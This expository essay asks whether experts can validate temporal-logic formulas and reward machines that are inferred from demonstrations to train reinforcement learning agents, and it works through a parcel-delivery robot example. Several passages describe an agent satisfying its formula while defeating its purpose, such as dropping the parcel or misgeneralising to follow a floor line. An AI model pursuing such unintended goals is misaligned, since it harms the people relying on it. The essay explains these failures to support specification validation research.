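# Can humans verify a learned objective? Interpretable formal specifications in reinforcement learning

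## Objectives, demonstrations and formal specifications

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Somebody has to supply the score, and a careless one can train the wrong behaviour. Some researchers therefore have a person demonstrate the task a few times. From the recordings, an algorithm infers a short formal statement of the task, such as a formula in temporal logic, a small automaton or a short program, and the agent trains on that statement. The researchers who build such methods often claim that an expert can read the statement and so check what the agent is trying to do. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) express the broader hope that formal methods could make robots that run on neural networks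 interpretable as well as safe.

The claim has several premises, any of which can fail on its own. The recordings have to determine what the task is. A person has to be able to judge a formula reliably by reading it. An agent trained on the right formula then has to end up pursuing it. Here, the *objective* is the standard used to score behaviour, in whatever form someone has written it. The *intent* is what the people responsible for the agent want, whether or not anyone has written it down.

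### Reinforcement learning

A robot might have to carry a parcel across a building to a loading dock while people walk about. The *state* at any moment is the situation of the robot and its surroundings, including where the robot and the people are and whether the parcel is still on board. The robot picks an *action*, such as moving left, and then receives a numerical *reward* and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, which in current robots is usually computed by a deep neural network. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives the standard mathematical model of this process, the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

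What counts is reward over time. If $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps from now, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for 0.729, so the agent does better to collect it sooner.

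Q-learning, a well-known method for finding such a policy, keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. Each estimate predicts the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the current pair a little towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for the new state. The table leads to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps returning to every pair. Large problems have too many states for a table and use a deep network instead, which lacks this guarantee.

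The agent receives its objective only through the reward. The *reward function*, which sets the reward for each state or step, is code. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a programmer has to write this function, because agents do not perceive reward in the world the way they perceive a wall, and that agents normally have no access to the code. The agent can observe the reward for its current situation, but not the reasoning behind it.

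### Demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

It is hard to write a good reward function for the parcel robot. If the function rewards only arrival, the robot may brush past people on the way. If it also deducts points for brushing past people, somebody has to decide how to weigh a near miss against a late parcel. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, observe that designing rewards is hard even for experts when a task has several goals, or goals in a fixed order, and that a poor design can lead to unsafe behaviour or an unfinished task.

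Someone who cannot write the reward function can often still steer the robot to the dock. A recording of that run is a *demonstration*, which Puranic and colleagues define as a finite sequence of state-action pairs. A *trace* is the sequence of states that one run produces, without the actions. They discard the actions when they compare a demonstration with a formula.

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations directly, by training a policy to copy what the teacher did in each state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses them indirectly. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that first searches for a reward function under which only the teacher's behaviour is optimal.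 Ordinary reinforcement learning on that function then produces a new agent, which should act like the teacher.

Ng and Russell, who posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, argued that the reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than the policy. The parcel robot's policy has to cover every corridor and every arrangement of people, whereas "get to the dock and keep away from people" fits on one line and still applies in another building. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their argument and calls the problem ill-posed, because many reward functions can produce the same observed behaviour.

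Inverse reinforcement learning in this form returns a function with fitted parameters, but the procedure does not ensure that a reader can interpret them. Algorithms that infer formulas are meant to return something a person can read, so they need a language in which to express those formulas.

### Temporal logic

A *specification* is an objective written in a language with exact rules of meaning, so that any behaviour either satisfies it or does not. Tasks unfold over time, so the language must express order and duration. One such language is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which has a small vocabulary. Amir Pnueli introduced it to the design of computer systems in 1977.

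At the bottom are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false of a single state, such as "the robot is in the break room". A labelling function takes a state and returns the propositions that hold in it. This link between a symbol and the sensor readings or states that make it true is the symbol's *grounding*. The connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" work as in everyday logic. LTL then adds operators for time:

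- "next $\varphi$" holds if $\varphi$ is true at the following step;
- "eventually $\varphi$", written $F$ or $\Diamond$, holds if $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step;
- "always $\varphi$", written $G$ or $\Box$, holds if $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step;
- "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", written $U$, holds if $\psi$ comes true at some point and $\varphi$ is true all the way up to it.

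Operators can nest, and most of the difficulty of reading LTL comes from there. Manganaris and colleagues give an example for a robot in an office building, here with one pair of brackets added:

$$\Box\Diamond O_1 \;\wedge\; \Box\Diamond O_2 \;\wedge\; \Box\,(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \;\wedge\; \Diamond B$$

The robot must visit each of two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and go to the break room at least once. "Always eventually" makes the visits endless because, at every moment, another visit still lies ahead. If the two operators were swapped, giving $\Diamond\Box O_1$, the robot would eventually have to stay in the first office forever.

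The same temporal operator can have different definitions. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" to require that $\varphi$ be true up to and including the moment $\psi$ becomes true, whereas Puranic and colleagues require it only up to the moment before. Definitions also differ in whether traces end. Researchers in verification often interpret LTL over infinite sequences, but recorded traces are finite. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, adopt a common convention for finite traces, under which "eventually" fails if the event has not happened by the end and "always" holds if nothing has violated it by then.

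Plain LTL has no numerical thresholds or deadlines, so a robot that must "eventually" reach the dock may take any amount of time. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time intervals, so that $F_{[0,4]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 4". Maler and Ničković, who introduced STL in 2004, illustrate it with a requirement that an electrical signal's absolute value always stay below 6 and that, whenever a trigger rises, this value drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

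### The parcel robot in signal temporal logic

Let $p$ be the robot's distance to the nearest person and $q$ its distance to the dock, both in metres, with one reading at each of the steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A specification for the task might be

$$\varphi \;=\; G_{[0,4]}\,(p > 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,4]}\,(q < 1)$$

In words: $p$ stays above 1 over steps 0 to 4, and $q$ falls below 1 at some step from 0 to 4.

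Every trace either satisfies this formula or violates it. A trace violates the first half if $p$ is 1 or less at any step, whatever the robot does afterwards. It violates the second half only if all five steps pass without the robot coming within a metre of the dock. In a similar example from Puranic and colleagues, a route across a six-by-six grid must reach the goal cell within nine steps and avoid the red cells. One of their two example routes meets both requirements. The other reaches the goal in time but crosses red cells, so it fails overall.

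A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how narrowly a signal satisfies or violates a specification. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, object that a signal just over a limit and a signal far over it get the same verdict, although noise or a rounding error could account for the first. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give an example of two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units", one of them so narrowly that a little random noise makes it violate the rule.

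They addressed this with *robustness*, a number that measures how far a trace that satisfies the formula is from violating it, or the reverse. The computation starts at the formula's thresholds and works outwards.

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| value above $c$ | value minus $c$ |
| value below $c$ | $c$ minus value |
| not $\varphi$ | the robustness of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
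| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
| always $\varphi$ over an interval | the minimum over the steps of the interval |
| eventually $\varphi$ over an interval | the maximum over the steps of the interval |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that "always" is an "and" over all time steps, so it takes the value at the worst step. "Eventually" is an "or" over those steps, so it takes the value at the best one.

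Suppose the robot approaches the dock at the same pace on two traces, with $q$ = 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It stays well away from people on the first trace and collides with someone halfway through the second.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traces: $q$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| $1 - q$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | maximum 1 |
| First trace: $p$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
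| $p - 1$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | minimum 1 |
| Second trace: $p$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| $p - 1$ | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | minimum −1 |

The formula joins its two halves with "and", so its robustness is the smaller of their two values. The first trace has robustness $\min(1, 1) = 1$ and the second $\min(-1, 1) = -1$.

A positive robustness means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates it. The size is the margin. On the first trace, every reading of $p$ and $q$ could be wrong by anything less than a metre without changing the verdict. A robustness of zero does not show whether the trace satisfies the formula, as Bartocci and colleagues note. Suppose the robot keeps the first trace's distance from people but stops exactly one metre short of the dock, with $q$ = 4, 3, 2, 1, 1. Its robustness is 0, and it violates the formula because 1 is not below 1. If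 the formula had allowed "at most 1", the robustness would still be 0, but the trace would satisfy it.

Minimum and maximum also discard information. A robot that stays two metres from somebody at all five steps scores 1, the same as the robot on the first trace, which comes that close only once. A robot that never has anyone within ten metres also scores 1. Since a distance cannot be negative, $1 - q$ cannot exceed 1, and no trace can score higher on this formula. Donzé and Maler describe the same loss with "eventually", which gives the same value to a signal that stays positive for most of the interval and to one with a single brief spike of equal height. They propose a second measure, for shifts in time, to tell such signals apart.

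Robustness is useful for training because it is a number and can serve as a reward. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), one example motion scores 0.1, while another enters a forbidden region and scores −0.05, which gives it a negative reward. Puranic and colleagues add the robustness of the run so far to the agent's reward at each step, and end the run as soon as it breaks a safety requirement.

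### The same task as a reward machine

A formula is one way to write an objective with exact rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed another, the *reward machine*, which is a finite automaton that gives reward according to the events seen so far. It has a few internal states. At each step it reads the set of events that are true at that moment, moves to a next state (possibly the same one) and outputs a reward. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot has the coffee. Delivering the coffee then ends the task with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration at any stage ends it with no reward.

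The parcel task needs three events: *close* ($p$ is 1 or less), *dock* ($q$ is below 1) and *last* (the step number is 4). The machine starts in the state "on the way".

| Machine state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the way | close | failed | 0 |
| on the way | dock, not close, not last | arrived | 0 |
| on the way | dock and last, not close | done | 1 |
| on the way | last, neither close nor dock | failed | 0 |
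| arrived | close | failed | 0 |
| arrived | last, not close | done | 1 |

In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The run ends when the machine reaches "done" or "failed". These are the accepting and rejecting states of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which tests a machine by running it on traces with known outcomes and checking whether each trace ends in the correct state. The first parcel trace stays in "on the way" through step 3, reaches the dock at step 4 and ends in "done" with a reward of 1. The second goes to "failed" at step 2, when $p$ is 0.

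Neither trace enters the state "arrived", which is for a robot that reaches the dock early, because the formula keeps the rule about people in force until step 4. The coffee machine has no such state, since delivery ends the task and later accidents are not penalized. Changing the parcel formula to "$p > 1$ until $q < 1$", with the same deadline, would have the same effect, but it would also change the objective. A robot that arrives at step 2 and bumps into a dock worker at step 3 violates the original formula but satisfies the new one.

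The machine's internal states also help the learning algorithm handle rewards that depend on earlier events. Two runs can be in the same place at step 4, with nobody near, and deserve different rewards because one reached the dock earlier and then moved off, while the other never got there. Q-learning uses only the present state, so it cannot distinguish them. If the agent takes both its own state and the machine's state as input, the two runs give it different inputs, and standard algorithms apply again.

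The reward machine still gives the same reward of 1 for a comfortable success and a narrow one, whereas robustness would give the comfortable success a higher score. Toro Icarte and colleagues also show that reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. This rules out keeping an open-ended count of how often something has happened, but still allows a fixed deadline such as step 4.

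Suppose the robot drops the parcel at step 1 of the first trace and drives on without it. Its distances to people and to the dock are the same as before, so the robustness is still 1 and the machine still gives a reward of 1. The policy could still be proved to satisfy the formula (verification), so only comparing the formula with what people wanted from the robot (validation) could expose the fault. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, treat a single behaviour that meets the specification but violates the intent as enough to show that the specification is invalid. Such a trace is an *edge case*, and it is easy to construct here because the formula has no term for the parcel.

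## What checking a learned objective requires

Hurley and colleagues take the distinction between verification and validation from an engineering standard of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. An earlier edition, IEEE's *Software Verification and Validation* (2004), sums up *verification* as "building the software correctly". *Validation* provides evidence that the software will "solve the right problem" and "satisfy intended use and user needs". The current edition (IEEE, 2025) applies the same distinction to hardware and whole systems.

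The standard applies both words to a product. When an agent trains on a formula, the formula has to express what users want from the product, so validation here examines the formula and not the finished robot. Not all writers on formal methods use the words this way. Manganaris and colleagues count falsification, a search for inputs that make a system violate its specification, among "validation methods", although such a search takes the specification as given and cannot reveal a fault in it.

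In the column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (Communications of the ACM, 2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. She had seen hundreds of such accidents in 40 years, and in none of them had programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She argues that formal verification would have prevented none of them, because it can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

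Her evidence is a personal collection of cases, and she does not explain in the column how she chose them. The cases also come from decades when people wrote most control software by hand. Training a neural network implements a requirement less reliably than programming it, so learned policies may fail in ways that her cases rarely include. Her point about proofs still applies, as the case of the dropped parcel illustrates.

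If the intent were written down formally, a program could check that the learned formula agrees with it, but validation would not be fully automated because somebody would still have to judge whether the formal statement of intent was right. Leveson makes the same objection to moving consistency checks to a higher level, which she says "only shifts the problem".

Jackson, Millett and Thomas edited a National Academies report that identifies the same misconceptions about software. In a letter, they supported her arguments but objected to establishing safety by analysis after the fact. They want safety requirements to shape a design from the start. An expert who first sees a formula after an algorithm has extracted it is doing the kind of analysis they object to.

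### Three meanings of "learned objective"

A "learned objective" can mean what the demonstrator wanted, the formula the agent trains on, or the goal the trained agent pursues. The parcel robot's demonstrator wanted the parcel at the dock and nobody hurt on the way. The formula includes only two distances and a deadline. The trained agent might have learned to follow a yellow line on the floor, because that line led to the dock in every training building. If so, it would go to a staircase in a building where the line led to one.

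A reader can directly inspect only the formula. The demonstrator's intent is partly unspoken, and may include requirements that nobody thinks of until they are violated. What the agent pursues depends on the weights of a neural network, and people usually infer it from the agent's behaviour.

A formal specification is easy to confuse with a policy. Hurley and colleagues say they present people with a "robot policy" when they show them an STL formula. This causes no problem in their experiment because they stipulate that the agent produces only trajectories that satisfy the formula. A trained network may violate the formula, so people can judge the formula correctly and still not know what the network will do.

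### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument that people can check an agent by reading its specification has five premises:

1. The demonstrations carry the intent.
2. The extracted formula captures what the demonstrations carry.
3. An expert who reads the formula can tell whether it matches the intent.
4. Each symbol in the formula is true exactly when the condition it names holds in the world.
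5. An agent that trains on the formula pursues it.

Demonstrations may not show what the demonstrator intended. If the parcel stayed on board in every recording, the recordings do not show whether keeping it there was part of the goal or incidental. An algorithm can fit every recording with a formula that leaves the parcel out.

The algorithm may also lose information that the recordings contain. For example, the recordings might include the parcel's weight on the robot, while the algorithm searches only for formulas about the distances $p$ and $q$. The algorithm might also set the minimum distance from people at 1 metre when the teacher never went closer than 2 metres. In both cases, the agent trains on the wrong objective even though the teacher demonstrated the task well.

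An expert who cannot tell whether a formula matches the intent will approve some wrong formulas and may reject some correct ones. A mistaken approval can be worse than no check, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for errors.

A failure of grounding is harder to notice. The robot may compute $p$ with a camera system that fails to recognize people in wheelchairs. It then records a comfortable distance while it hits someone, and the run still satisfies the formula. More generally, Leveson writes that when a controller's unsafe action leads to an accident, the most common cause is that the controller has a wrong model of the process it controls. Her examples include a pilot who wrongly thinks the aircraft is not in a stall and so does not act to recover.

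The last premise fails for the agent that follows the yellow line, a kind of failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In such cases, the expert can judge the formula correctly but still be wrong about how the robot will behave.

How a formula was extracted matters less when an expert can read it and judge it correctly. Poor demonstrations or a poor algorithm then waste time by producing formulas that the expert rejects, but no bad objective is accepted. Without such an expert, the quality of the objective depends entirely on the demonstrations and the algorithm, and a readable formula is no safer than an unreadable one. Even an excellent reader can't detect bad grounding or a misgeneralised goal from the formula, because its text is the same whether or not these faults are present.

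### Restating a formula, checking one trace and checking them all

Validating a formula means judging whether every trace that satisfies it would be acceptable. An expert who is said to "read" a formula may be able to do this, or may only be able to restate the formula in words or judge whether one particular trace satisfies it.

Anyone who has learned the symbols can restate the parcel formula without knowing anything about parcels or docks, and so could a translation program. Even if the restatement is perfect, nobody has yet compared the formula with what the robot is meant to do.

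Judging a single trace is mostly arithmetic. For the parcel formula, it takes at most ten comparisons.

Judging all satisfying traces has no such stopping point. Suppose the sensors round each distance to a whole number of metres from 0 to 10. The rule about people then allows nine values of $p$ at each of five steps, which gives $9^5 = 59{,}049$ sequences. The rule about the dock allows every sequence in which $q$ is 0 at least once, which gives $11^5 - 10^5 = 61{,}051$. Together the two rules allow about 3.6 billion combinations. The robot's limited speed rules out many of them, but the formula does not include that limit, so the reader has to know it. The count also ignores everything other than the two distances that might vary between runs.

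Nobody can check billions of traces one at a time, so a reader has to look for kinds of behaviour that satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. The robot could lose the parcel on the way. It could drive straight at people and swerve when they are 1.1 metres away. It could reach the dock at step 2 and leave with the parcel before anyone unloads it, because "eventually" requires only one moment at the dock. To find the first two cases, the reader has to think of quantities that are not in the formula.

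A little set notation makes the difference exact. Let $T(\pi)$ be the set of traces that the policy $\pi$ can produce, $S(\varphi)$ the set of traces that satisfy the formula, and $A$ the set of traces that the people responsible would accept. They want

$$T(\pi)\;\subseteq\; S(\varphi)\;\subseteq\; A$$

Verification establishes the left-hand inclusion and validation the right-hand one. If both hold, the policy produces only acceptable traces. Finding a thousand acceptable traces does not establish the right-hand inclusion, because a single edge case, a trace in $S(\varphi)$ but outside $A$, refutes it. An invalid formula does not always lead to harm, since a particular policy may never produce such a trace. But a reward that depends only on satisfying the formula gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

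Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this judgement in an experiment reported in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification for one team's movements. The specification counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants could also answer that no plan could satisfy it. This option is useful because an unsatisfiable specification passes the inclusion test. If the parcel robot starts ten metres from the dock and moves one metre per step, no trace satisfies the formula, so $S(\varphi)$ is empty and $S(\varphi) \subseteq A$ holds trivially, even though the specification is useless.

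The same formula can therefore be sound from one starting position and useless from another, so the reader judges the formula together with a setting. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference system, whose software was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when it was reused in the Ariane 5.

A formula can also be too strict. If a dock worker walks up to the robot at step 4 to take the parcel, $p$ falls below 1 and the run counts as a failure, even though it is exactly what the demonstrator wanted. Such a trace lies in $A$ but outside $S(\varphi)$. These traces are not rare, and a reader who looks only for unacceptable behaviour will miss them.

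People who are good at one of these tasks may not be good at another. Hurley and colleagues found that people who could construct satisfying traces did not always judge validity correctly. Siu and colleagues think judging the whole specification is closer to practical work than matching traces one by one, because an operator is more likely to review a system's rules than to check many runs against them.

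A readability study can also fail to test whether participants can validate a specification. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson argue that only people can determine whether a specification meets engineering expectations, such as whether it includes every condition under which an aircraft's elevator must move to keep the aircraft stable. For the study's objective questions, participants had to find a passage, explain a line of notation, work out the system's output for a given input, and modify the specification. A participant could answer all of these correctly even if the specification lacked one of the elevator's conditions.

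### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers who recommend formal specifications usually call them interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that the word covers several different properties and that papers often claim interpretability without defining it. He mainly discusses supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples. He sets reinforcement learning aside, but his distinctions also apply well to formulas.

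| Property | Meaning | The parcel formula |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | yes, in ten comparisons |
| Decomposability | each part has an intuitive explanation | yes: two distances, two thresholds and a time limit |
| Algorithmic transparency | people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, such as whether it reaches a unique solution | depends on the extraction method, not on the formula |
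| Post-hoc interpretability | an explanation conveys something useful without showing how the model works | not needed to calculate the verdict |

The parcel formula does almost as well as possible on the first two rows, yet it has no term for the parcel. A person can therefore understand both the parts of a formula and the formula as a whole without learning whether it is the right one.

Siu and colleagues infer from the literature what researchers in formal logic seem to mean by the word. Most or all of the numbers in a specification have a stated meaning, and sometimes the specification is also not too large, though nobody fixes a limit. These are roughly decomposability and simulatability. As an example of a simple result, they quote a learned STL formula of the form

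$$(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2)\;\vee\;(\neg\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_3)$$

where $\varphi_1$ is $G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$, $\varphi_2$ is $G_{[473,490]}(v_y \ge 3.31)$ and $\varphi_3$ is $F_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$. In words, if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then $v_y$ must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise, $y$ must fall below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. The translation is complete, yet it gives no clue to whether 1.69 is the right threshold or what could go wrong just below it.

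Formulas can also be long. Lipton denies that rule systems and decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a long rule list or deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also gives the example of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma, which was true in the data because those patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low. A reader could see from the model alone that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but would need to know about hospital practice to see the danger.

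Lipton also observes that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective of learning differs from what matters in real use. They expect interpretation to serve the aims that nobody managed to formalize. But the text of a learned specification is itself the formal objective, so the reader has to supply the aims it omits.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, start from what a person needs to know. They adapt Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, which researchers first applied to pilots in automated cockpits. The first level, perception, is knowing what the system did or is doing. The second, comprehension, is understanding why it did so and how that relates to its goals. The third, projection or prediction, is knowing what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, or what would have led to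 a different outcome.

For the parcel robot, perception is seeing it turn left at a junction. Comprehension is knowing that it turned left to keep a metre away from a person in the corridor. Projection is knowing that it will wait at the next doorway if people are standing there. Sanneman and Shah place an agent's goals, constraints and rewards at the level of comprehension, and a readable specification consists of this information. Hurley and colleagues use the framework to argue that validation requires a strong ability to predict behaviour. They add that validation is particularly demanding because the reader has to consider every consequence, not just the next action or a similar case.

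A specification may therefore help people without letting them validate it. It could explain a puzzling turn, or give two engineers an exact text to argue over. Experiments are needed to determine whether people can also predict its consequences. Sanneman and Shah describe a technique of Endsley's that compares what a person believes about a situation with the actual situation. A similar test of validation needs a known right answer, so the experimenters have to define an intent precisely enough to score the replies.

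### How often researchers tested the claim

Siu and colleagues examined how much evidence researchers had offered that temporal logic is readable. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2012 to 2022 using "temporal logic" together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 were on topic, meaning that they claimed people can interpret formal specifications or used specifications to make an automated process more interpretable.

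They then scored the 25 papers by a procedure adapted from an earlier audit of explainable AI. A paper received one point if it cited social-science research showing that its way of improving interpretability suited human readers, and two if it also built the cited method into its algorithm. Twenty-two papers scored zero, three scored one and none scored two. A paper could earn a separate point for an experiment in which people other than the authors interpreted the specifications, but none did.

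The audit used one query on one database, so it would miss a paper about "readable" automata or programs. It also measured only the evidence that researchers offered, so their formulas may still have been readable. Even so, tests with outside readers were probably uncommon. If one paper in eight had included such a test, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of finding none in a random sample of 25 papers.

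The way papers present learned formulas may have helped to hide the gap. Siu and colleagues note that researchers typically translate their formulas into English by hand for publication, so readers see a formula beside a clear sentence by someone who already knows what it is meant to express. An expert who gets a new formula from an algorithm has no such sentence.

Claims of interpretability continued after the period of the audit. Hurley and colleagues list six papers from 2019 to 2024 that describe their learned policies as interpretable to humans. All six provide evidence that the learning worked but no evidence that people could interpret the result. Hurley and colleagues compare this to calling a learning method accurate without reporting its accuracy.

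In a December 2025 survey, Manganaris and colleagues express hope for interpretable robots but cite no test with human readers to support it. One survey cannot show how common this practice remains, but it appeared more than two years after Siu and colleagues urged researchers to stop making the broad claim without evidence.

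## How a readable objective is extracted from demonstrations

A method for extracting an objective from demonstrations needs a set of recordings, a space of candidate objectives, a rule for scoring the candidates and a way to search among them. Readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret the result, because some rules can select a formula that every demonstration violates.

Software engineers extracted specifications before roboticists did, and they call it specification mining. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) credits the term to Ammons and colleagues, who described the behaviour of programs with finite state machines. In 2015, Lemieux and colleagues built Texada, the first tool to support every LTL formula over finite traces. These tools analyse programs, which usually do the same thing each time they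 run, whereas a robot's actions can fail by chance.

### Searching for a formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the idea to agents whose actions have uncertain results. They had two reasons for preferring LTL to the reward functions of inverse reinforcement learning. Human instructors may find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals may depend on the order of events in ways that a reward function cannot express. (A reward machine avoids the problem with order.)

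Their algorithm takes a few recorded runs and a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action. It searches among LTL formulas that begin with "always". Any behaviour satisfies an empty formula such as "always true", so the scoring rule compares the demonstrator with an agent that picks actions at random. A yes-or-no verdict would be too coarse for this comparison, because it treats a demonstrator who nearly always kept a rule like one who never did. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore define a *violation cost*, the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete from a run $\tau$ to make the rest satisfy the formula:

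$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau)=\min_{N}\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^{t}$$

Here $N$ ranges over the sets of steps whose deletion leaves a run that satisfies $\varphi$. If the parcel robot comes too close to somebody only at step 2, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then "always more than a metre from people" has a violation cost of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. For $m$ demonstrations, the score of a formula is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau^{i})\;-\;m\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\text{random agent})$$

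A low score means the demonstrator violated the formula much less than a random agent would. The LTL formulas here apply to infinite runs, but recordings are finite, so the algorithm models the demonstrator as acting at random after the last recorded step.

The search uses genetic programming. It starts with a population of 100 formulas and, over 50 generations, swaps and alters parts of them and keeps the better ones. The algorithm also counts each formula's symbols to keep the formulas short. It returns every formula that no other formula beats on both score and length, and the designer chooses among them.

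In the simpler of two tests, the world has a good state and a bad state, and the action "try" leads to the good state only 1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator keeps trying and nearly always fails. The correct formula is "always good", but the search returned it in only 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18 it returned "always false", which had the same score even though no behaviour can satisfy it. Kasenberg and Scheutz then changed the scoring rule to calculate the expected violation cost of an agent that chooses only among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation. With this rule, the search returned "always good" in all 20 runs.

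The other test uses a vacuum-cleaning robot that must stop to recharge. Its demonstrator followed the formula in the last row of this table, which roughly means "at all times, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The scores in the table come from the action-based rule.

| Formula | Symbols | Score | Runs that returned it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G\ \text{roomClean}$ | 2 | −72.74 | 20 |
| $G\,F\ \text{roomClean}$ | 3 | −75.16 | 20 |
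| $G\,((X\ \text{roomClean}) \vee \text{vacuum})$ | 5 | −75.65 | 2 |
| $G\,((X\ \text{vacuum})\ U\ \text{roomClean})$ | 5 | −75.11 | 0 |

The formula in the top row is easy to read. It means that the room is always clean, but the room was dirty at every step of every demonstration. It started with five units of dirt and still had one when the recording ended, after the robot had recharged twice. The formula scores well because it is very short and a random agent would violate it more severely than the robot did. It describes what the robot was working towards, but if used to test whether a run is acceptable, it would reject all of the teacher's own demonstrations.

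Kasenberg and Scheutz say this formula is arguably a better description than the original because it is simpler and leads to the same behaviour. They concede that an ordinary reward function could express both tasks and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster. They did not ask human instructors to read the formulas. Their experiments therefore test neither of their reasons for choosing LTL.

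### The cost of finding a short formula

The cleaning robot's world has only 77 states, but the search with action-based scoring took about nine hours on average. Part of that time goes into scoring, since the algorithm has to build an automaton for each formula and work through the states of the world with it. The number of candidates is the other difficulty. Raha and colleagues give the number of LTL formulas with $k$ symbols as approximately

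$$\frac{\sqrt{14}\cdot 7^{k}}{2\sqrt{\pi k^{3}}}$$

Each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible formulas by a factor that approaches seven. There are about 100 million times as many formulas with 20 symbols as with 10.

A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Raha and colleagues cite proofs that finding the smallest formula that separates positive traces from negative ones is NP-hard, even if the formula can use very few of LTL's operators. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that always grows at most polynomially with the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

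Some researchers still use a general-purpose constraint solver to look for the smallest formula. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, represent a candidate formula as a tree with a fixed number of nodes. Yes-or-no variables determine the symbol at each node, and further constraints make the formula agree with the traces. They extend this approach to allow for faulty sensors. For example, if at most one reading is wrong, a recorded trace of two steps with two propositions has five possible originals, and the formula must fit at least one of them.

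Fahim and colleagues justify the preference for small formulas by saying that people generally find them easier to interpret. That is plausible when the task is to restate a formula in words. But brevity is a drawback for validation, because the search leaves out every condition it does not need to tell the examples apart, such as keeping a parcel on board when no recording shows it falling off.

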